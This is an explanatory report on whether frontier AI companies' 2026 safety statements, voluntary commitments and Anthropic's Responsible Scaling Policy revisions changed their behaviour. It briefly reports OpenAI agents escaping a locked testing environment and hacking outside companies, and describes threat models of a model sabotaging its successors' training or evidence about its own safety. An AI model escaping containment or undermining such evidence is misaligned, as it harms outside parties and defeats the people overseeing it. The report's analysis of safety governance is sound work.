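# AI companies' consensus on safety in 2026, and whether their behaviour has changed

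## What counts as a consensus, a commitment and a change in behaviour?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, operate a computer and work through long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are among the best known. Although these companies compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, many of their leaders and employees agreed publicly in 2026 that the technology carries severe risks and that its development should slow.

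On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for US government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wanted the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026). They did not promise to slow down themselves, and few employees could make that promise on their company's behalf.

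A consensus is agreement among people about what is true or what ought to happen. A commitment is a promise to do something, and a change in behaviour is something a company does differently. Staff at rival companies can reach a consensus without their employers making a commitment or changing their behaviour, so each of the three needs its own evidence.

### The risks at issue

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. When AI companies talk about catastrophe, they mostly mean misuse for cyber or biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and AI that speeds up AI research.

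Cyber misuse is the easiest to picture. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. With biological misuse, the concern is how much expertise a model can replace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to design a new weapon. Companies cannot always tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report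 that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Loss of control is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's policy covers systems with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, which might carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety. A milder control failure has already happened. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies.

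AI that does AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Anthropic will consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In the company's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, a ninefold advance in all, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold advance. In June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, but writing code is only part of research, so this does not show that the threshold is near.

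In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of these risks depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the view that careful companies should build AI. But if he is right, how companies behave matters much more than how worried they are about these risks.

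### From a stated concern to a binding obligation

Public positions on safety differ in what happens when a company changes its mind.

A company that only states a concern has made no promise it could later break. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, two co-founders of xAI, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement specifies no action, deadline or responsible party, so someone could sign it and order a larger training run the same day without contradicting it. "Pacing the Frontier" is more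 specific, but it calls for action by a government.

A company policy is more detailed, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The early versions contained a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that a document its author can change at any time rests on trust. Anthropic did make its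 changes openly, and it keeps a dated public log of each revision.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to do something specific that no law requires. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are an example. The British and South Korean governments announced the wording, so no single company can quietly edit it. A company can still ignore it, since the text sets no penalty. American consumer law may offer a weak substitute for one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

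A binding obligation is a duty that a regulator or court can enforce with penalties or orders. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary (Anthropic, 2026).

Even a binding obligation can leave a company a lot of discretion. Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts this gap with a stronger federal proposal. Most risk management in the industry was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026.

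### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

The extinction statement gave companies nothing to carry out. Two months later the Biden administration obtained something more definite. On July 21, 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. The companies agreed to:

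- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons and any capacity of a model to copy itself
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
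- publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model
- give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as publishing a report on a new model. Others, like giving research "priority", are so loose that almost any company could claim to comply. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and the White House described them as only a first step toward binding obligations.

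Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the 16th to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI never joined.

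It did sign in Seoul, where the group of signatories was much less American. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and China's Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

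The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In its framework, each company was to define the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that threshold, and set out what it would do if a model reached it. In the strongest clause, the companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

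On paper that is a promise to stop, but the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves much to the company's own judgement. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from bodies it trusts, including its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. It may change its approach as the science develops, provided that it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold sensitive commercial information. Bengio welcomed the pledge at the time but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

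### Why cheap talk is weak evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs nothing and doesn't bind the sender to anything. Such a message is weak evidence about the sender because many different kinds of sender would send it. Suppose there are two types of company that look alike from outside. Careful companies would give up profit for safety, while careless ones would not but want regulators, recruits and customers to believe they would. Both have reason to sign a statement of concern. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones sign, an observer who starts at even odds should raise the chance that a signatory is careful only from 50% to about 51%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90).

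Costly actions can be better evidence that a company is careful, if the cost falls in the right range. Let *c* be the cost of an action, *r* the value to the company of looking responsible, and *s* the extra value that a careful company places on the safety gained. A careless company acts when *r* is greater than *c*, and a careful one acts when *r* + *s* is greater than *c*. Only careful companies act, therefore, when *c* lies between *r* and *r* + *s*. Below that range both types act, and above it neither does. Real companies don't divide so neatly, so suppose that 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones take the action. Seeing a company take it then raises the observer's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to about 86%.

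A large safety budget therefore proves little by itself about whether a company cares about safety. An expensive safety programme may recover its cost by winning government contracts and making hiring easier, in which case a careless company would run one too.

A public statement can be useful even if it isn't binding. If every company would willingly slow down provided that the others did, the main obstacle is doubt about the others, and a statement can reduce it. The Center for AI Safety had something like this in mind when it said that its statement should create common knowledge of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. Axios instead sees the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing ahead whatever its rivals do. Statements help far less in that situation, and even a sincere one needs some form of enforcement. Much of the disagreement over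 the 2026 statements is about which description fits the industry better, and the answer may differ from company to company.

A sufficiently specific statement can also harm a company's reputation later if the company doesn't act on it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that the old pause pledge increased the damage Anthropic's reputation would suffer if it released a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously. They were less concerned about losing the pledge because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the pledge had always had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. They also report Anthropic's own point that a company has a motive not to declare that it has reached a danger threshold when reaching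 it triggers a very burdensome response.

### Four tests

A company has changed its behaviour if it acts differently from how it would have acted without the concern or the promise. Nobody can observe what it would have done, but four questions help to estimate it.

1. Did the action cost the company something? The cost may be money, a delayed product, or staff and computing power moved from other work. Signing a statement costs next to nothing. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, at what it later called reasonable cost to its operations, so that action passes, if modestly.

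2. Would it have happened anyway? The White House signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which a company guards for commercial reasons whether or not it worries about safety. A legal duty complicates the answer too. Once a law requires a safety framework, publishing one says little about a company's goodwill, though the public may benefit just as much.

3. Can outsiders check it? Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Independent review starts only under narrow conditions.

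4. Has it lasted? Anthropic's pause pledge stood for almost two and a half years. The company removed it before its models reached the levels at which it expected the required safeguards to become hardest to provide, and those were the levels at which the pledge would have mattered most.

An invented example shows how the answers combine. In March, a company called Larkfield announces that it will hold back its new model for 60 days so that outside testers can examine it. The model should earn $5 million a day, so the delay appears to cost Larkfield $300 million. Then a supplier accidentally reveals that Larkfield's data centre cannot run the model for the first 40 of those days. Larkfield would have had to wait that long anyway, so the promise adds only 20 days of delay and costs at most $100 million, or less if customers merely postpone their spending.

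Larkfield names the testers and lets them publish their findings and the date their access began. If it had only written a blog post, outsiders could not have told whether it spent the 60 days on testing or on waiting for the data centre. In the autumn a rival releases a stronger model, and Larkfield gives the testers of its next model one week. The spring delay was real and the company paid for part of it, but competition was weak then, and by the autumn the company was no longer willing to do the same.

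## How well did companies keep their earlier promises?

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had been making public safety promises for three years, and outside researchers had checked many of them, with mixed results. The leading companies could show that they had done most of what they promised the White House, and they published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. But the frameworks left them wide discretion, and by July 2026 four of the companies had weakened or dropped their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

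### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept the eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point for an indicator only if something it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it complied.

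Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% suggests that the commitments were hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of the disagreement.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

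Companies would probably have earned some of these points without promising anything. For example, all 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were comfortable signing early, and they overstate how much signing changed companies' behaviour.

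Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of either 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures because it is inconsistent about Palantir, which it lists among eleven companies with no points but gives full marks in the detailed results. Apple, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that scored zero. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Half the companies showed no such scheme covering their AI systems, which is odd because a company that wants these reports has every reason to advertise the reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but companies that make no image or audio models automatically received full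 credit.

A company could miss a point without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The points also count equally, so the seven indicators for public reporting outweigh the three for weight security. A company can therefore score well by publishing a lot, even if the public can't tell whether someone could steal its models. The White House had set up no procedure for monitoring compliance, and without one, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

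### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it only requires seeing whether the document exists. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It includes IBM and Samsung in neither group. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without a framework, so IBM and Samsung are presumably the other two.

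The contents of these documents are harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "may consider".

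Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its practices. Still, a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so inexperience explains only part of the shortfall.

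The frameworks are strongest on who decides whether a model may go ahead, and on what basis. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% there. They are much weaker on measures that would let others stop or contradict those decision-makers. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit of AI risks, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can decide without it. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

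These scores are for documents, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. The framework's draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August 2025. A company can also do more than it writes down. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers a wider range of company practices, places Google DeepMind far above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues have Meta one point ahead. SaferAI also helped G42, one of the companies it rated, write the framework that came third.

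### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Stelling and colleagues gave their top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and gave up the pledge.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to test whether a model was comfortably below certain capability thresholds. If it could not show that, it had to treat the model as having crossed them and apply a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3). The policy then laid down what would happen if those safeguards were not ready:

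1. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network.
2. If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one instead. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

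Anthropic expected to need the second step only rarely. The escape clause mentioned earlier was in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a careless rival, but required the company to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved many of the stricter requirements into the recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

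| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training | No general duty to pause; delay only in two defined situations |
| A model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 ones |
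| A model could help expert teams develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3-level protections for a wider range of uses; stronger security only as an industry recommendation |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, plus a written case that the risks are acceptable | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and public reports; a strong argument for safety only as an industry recommendation |
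| Rivals lack comparable safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic may proceed, if it explains its reasoning and describes its lobbying; its board and an outside trust must approve |
| Outside scrutiny | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, reports on risk every three to six months, and outside review of some of those reports |

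Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of safety argument. Anthropic must then match their standard before it continues.

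Anthropic's clauses on delaying development leave out a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, which is when the temptation to skip safeguards is greatest. They also cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would not trigger a delay, whereas under the old policy it could have stopped training. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation described in the clauses applies. Later versions of the policy, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the one that took effect in July, kept an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

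In return, Anthropic must now use its risk reports to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Outsiders can examine more than they could under the old policy, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

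Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In October 2024 it changed the interval for thorough retesting from three months of accumulated improvements to six, and it dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's measured abilities and the danger threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes in its changelog. It justified the insider exclusion by arguing that mass misuse of a model was more likely to come from users tricking it past its safeguards than from an employee stealing it. Anthropic also added requirements in these years, such as a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

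#### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

The most important of Anthropic's several reasons for the February revision is that one company's pause might not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Anthropic said in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

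Another reason is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results gave it a weak case, and politics in Washington had turned against regulation.

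Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and is likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it decided against defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, because that would have defeated the policy's purpose.

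Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the pledge core to Anthropic's safety effort, according to the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and the old policy's footnote already allowed for it. Stelling and colleagues warned before the revision that companies which measure their risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time, because each can point to another that is no safer.

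The argument from blurry thresholds seems weaker than the argument from competition. Under the old policy, if it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic already had to act as though it had. Uncertainty is a reason to improve the tests, and perhaps to expect less from them as a way of persuading governments, but it does not by itself explain why failing them should have milder consequences. As for competition, whether a pause by Anthropic alone would help depends on whether rivals would fill the gap and whether governments would take notice. Nobody knows, because Anthropic never had to pause on these grounds.

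Even some outsiders sympathetic to Anthropic's position saw the change as a bad sign about the field. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, told TIME that the company was moving to "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

The public rules of Anthropic's old policy had always let the board approve changes that the company published in advance, so Anthropic did not break the policy by replacing it. Anyone who had relied on the pledge still lost its protection.

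### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. The institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, asked seven AI and governance experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These areas range from current harms to existential safety, which means keeping very advanced AI under human control. The experts used public material up to June 3, 2026 and answers to a survey. Each expert graded the companies against absolute standards, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The July edition is the fourth and latest.

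The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, unchanged from December 2025. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, level with Google DeepMind. Meta rose from D to D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI and China's DeepSeek fell from D to F, and the French company Mistral, graded for the first time, came last with an F. On existential safety, the best grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

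Seven of these nine companies also appear in one or both of the earlier studies. The table shows their results alongside those of Microsoft and Amazon, which the institute did not grade.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | Safety index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C |
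| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | did not sign | none published | D- |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures, which makes the ranking fairly believable. The absolute grades are less trustworthy because they depend on what each group of researchers thinks a company should do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Companies also score higher on all three measures for being open. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the panel evidence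 it can credit, and the index cannot separate the two effects.

Mistral, which did not answer, objects to the method. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral told Axios that its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy these models, and can build in the safety controls their situation requires. It added that having a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is also a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on that risk.

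Openness can explain only part of Mistral's low score. A panel that looks for monitoring of users and the ability to withdraw a model will tend to mark down a company that hands its models over. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that the three Chinese companies in the index also release open models and finished in the bottom half. But one of them, Z.ai, scored 0.88 on the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, while Mistral scored 0.33. A company that releases a model's weights can still test the model first and publish a safety framework. Testing before release is arguably more important for a downloadable model, since the developer can't recall the copies. Mistral promised a safety framework in Seoul, and in July 2026 the institute was still urging it to publish a full one.

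### Other retreats before August 2026

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the four made their restraint depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers argued that these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That is harsher than Anthropic's text supports, since the company still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to justify the risks it takes. But none of the four still offers a firm, unilateral promise to stop.

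Over the same period, the frameworks grew longer and described dangers more thoroughly, but companies promised less about what they would do if they found them. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies threats. The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. It found that they still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

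Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also each banned military uses of their technology. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. This is useful evidence about how well companies keep their promises, because the bans were clear rules in their own policies and the companies abandoned them once there were large customers for military work. However, military work is a different matter from catastrophic accidents, and a company may sincerely change its mind about helping a democratic government defend itself.

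The panel criticised Anthropic in particular for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed around 120 girls, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that even its use in such a strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic still refuses to support domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the Pentagon banned the company in a dispute over AI safety, which suggests that Anthropic was penalised for keeping these limits.

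## What did company leaders and staff say about safety in 2026?

While AI companies loosened their written promises, their leaders spoke more bluntly about the danger. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford that AI was a "species-level transition" and that the public was "right to be concerned" about its safety. He also supported periodic independent evaluations of models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In June Amodei argued that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That month Anthropic proposed requiring large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies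 from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In each of these cases, one company or its leader was speaking alone. In July the employees of rival companies signed the same text.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the July 28 statement in full. Its signatories say that the leading AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need the option to slow down to allow time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government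 to support an international effort to develop them.

They don't say what the tools would be. Nolan reports that some experts are thinking of something like nuclear arms control, in which countries agree to limits and verify one another's compliance.

The statement contains no request to slow down now, no limit on training runs, and no level of danger at which pacing should begin. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

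Zvi thinks this restraint helped attract so many signatories. People could sign without believing it was time to slow down or accepting a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objects that the phrase "emerging risks" is too vague. It could mean the security failures of today's models or future machines that displace humanity, and he suspects that signatories and the public read it differently. Zvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous and defends it as a way to win broad support. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how worried the signatory is.

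Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that it expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The next day Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reports.

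Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but Zvi mentions no endorsement from either company. He describes SpaceXAI as the only conspicuous absence.

### Who signed, and what the numbers can show

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, contains 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) appear only as anonymous employees of a named company. The total soon passed 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, gives about 1,337.

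The table combines the first-day list with a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which Zvi quotes. Trask divided the number of signatories at each of three companies by its employee count on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories on the first-day list | Share of the list | Signatories as a share of staff (Trask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
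| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

By this estimate, Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. The Google figure is the least reliable, because Trask counted signatories from across Google, including Google Cloud, but divided by only about 10,000 employees, far fewer than Google has. The share within DeepMind is therefore probably lower than 1.9%.

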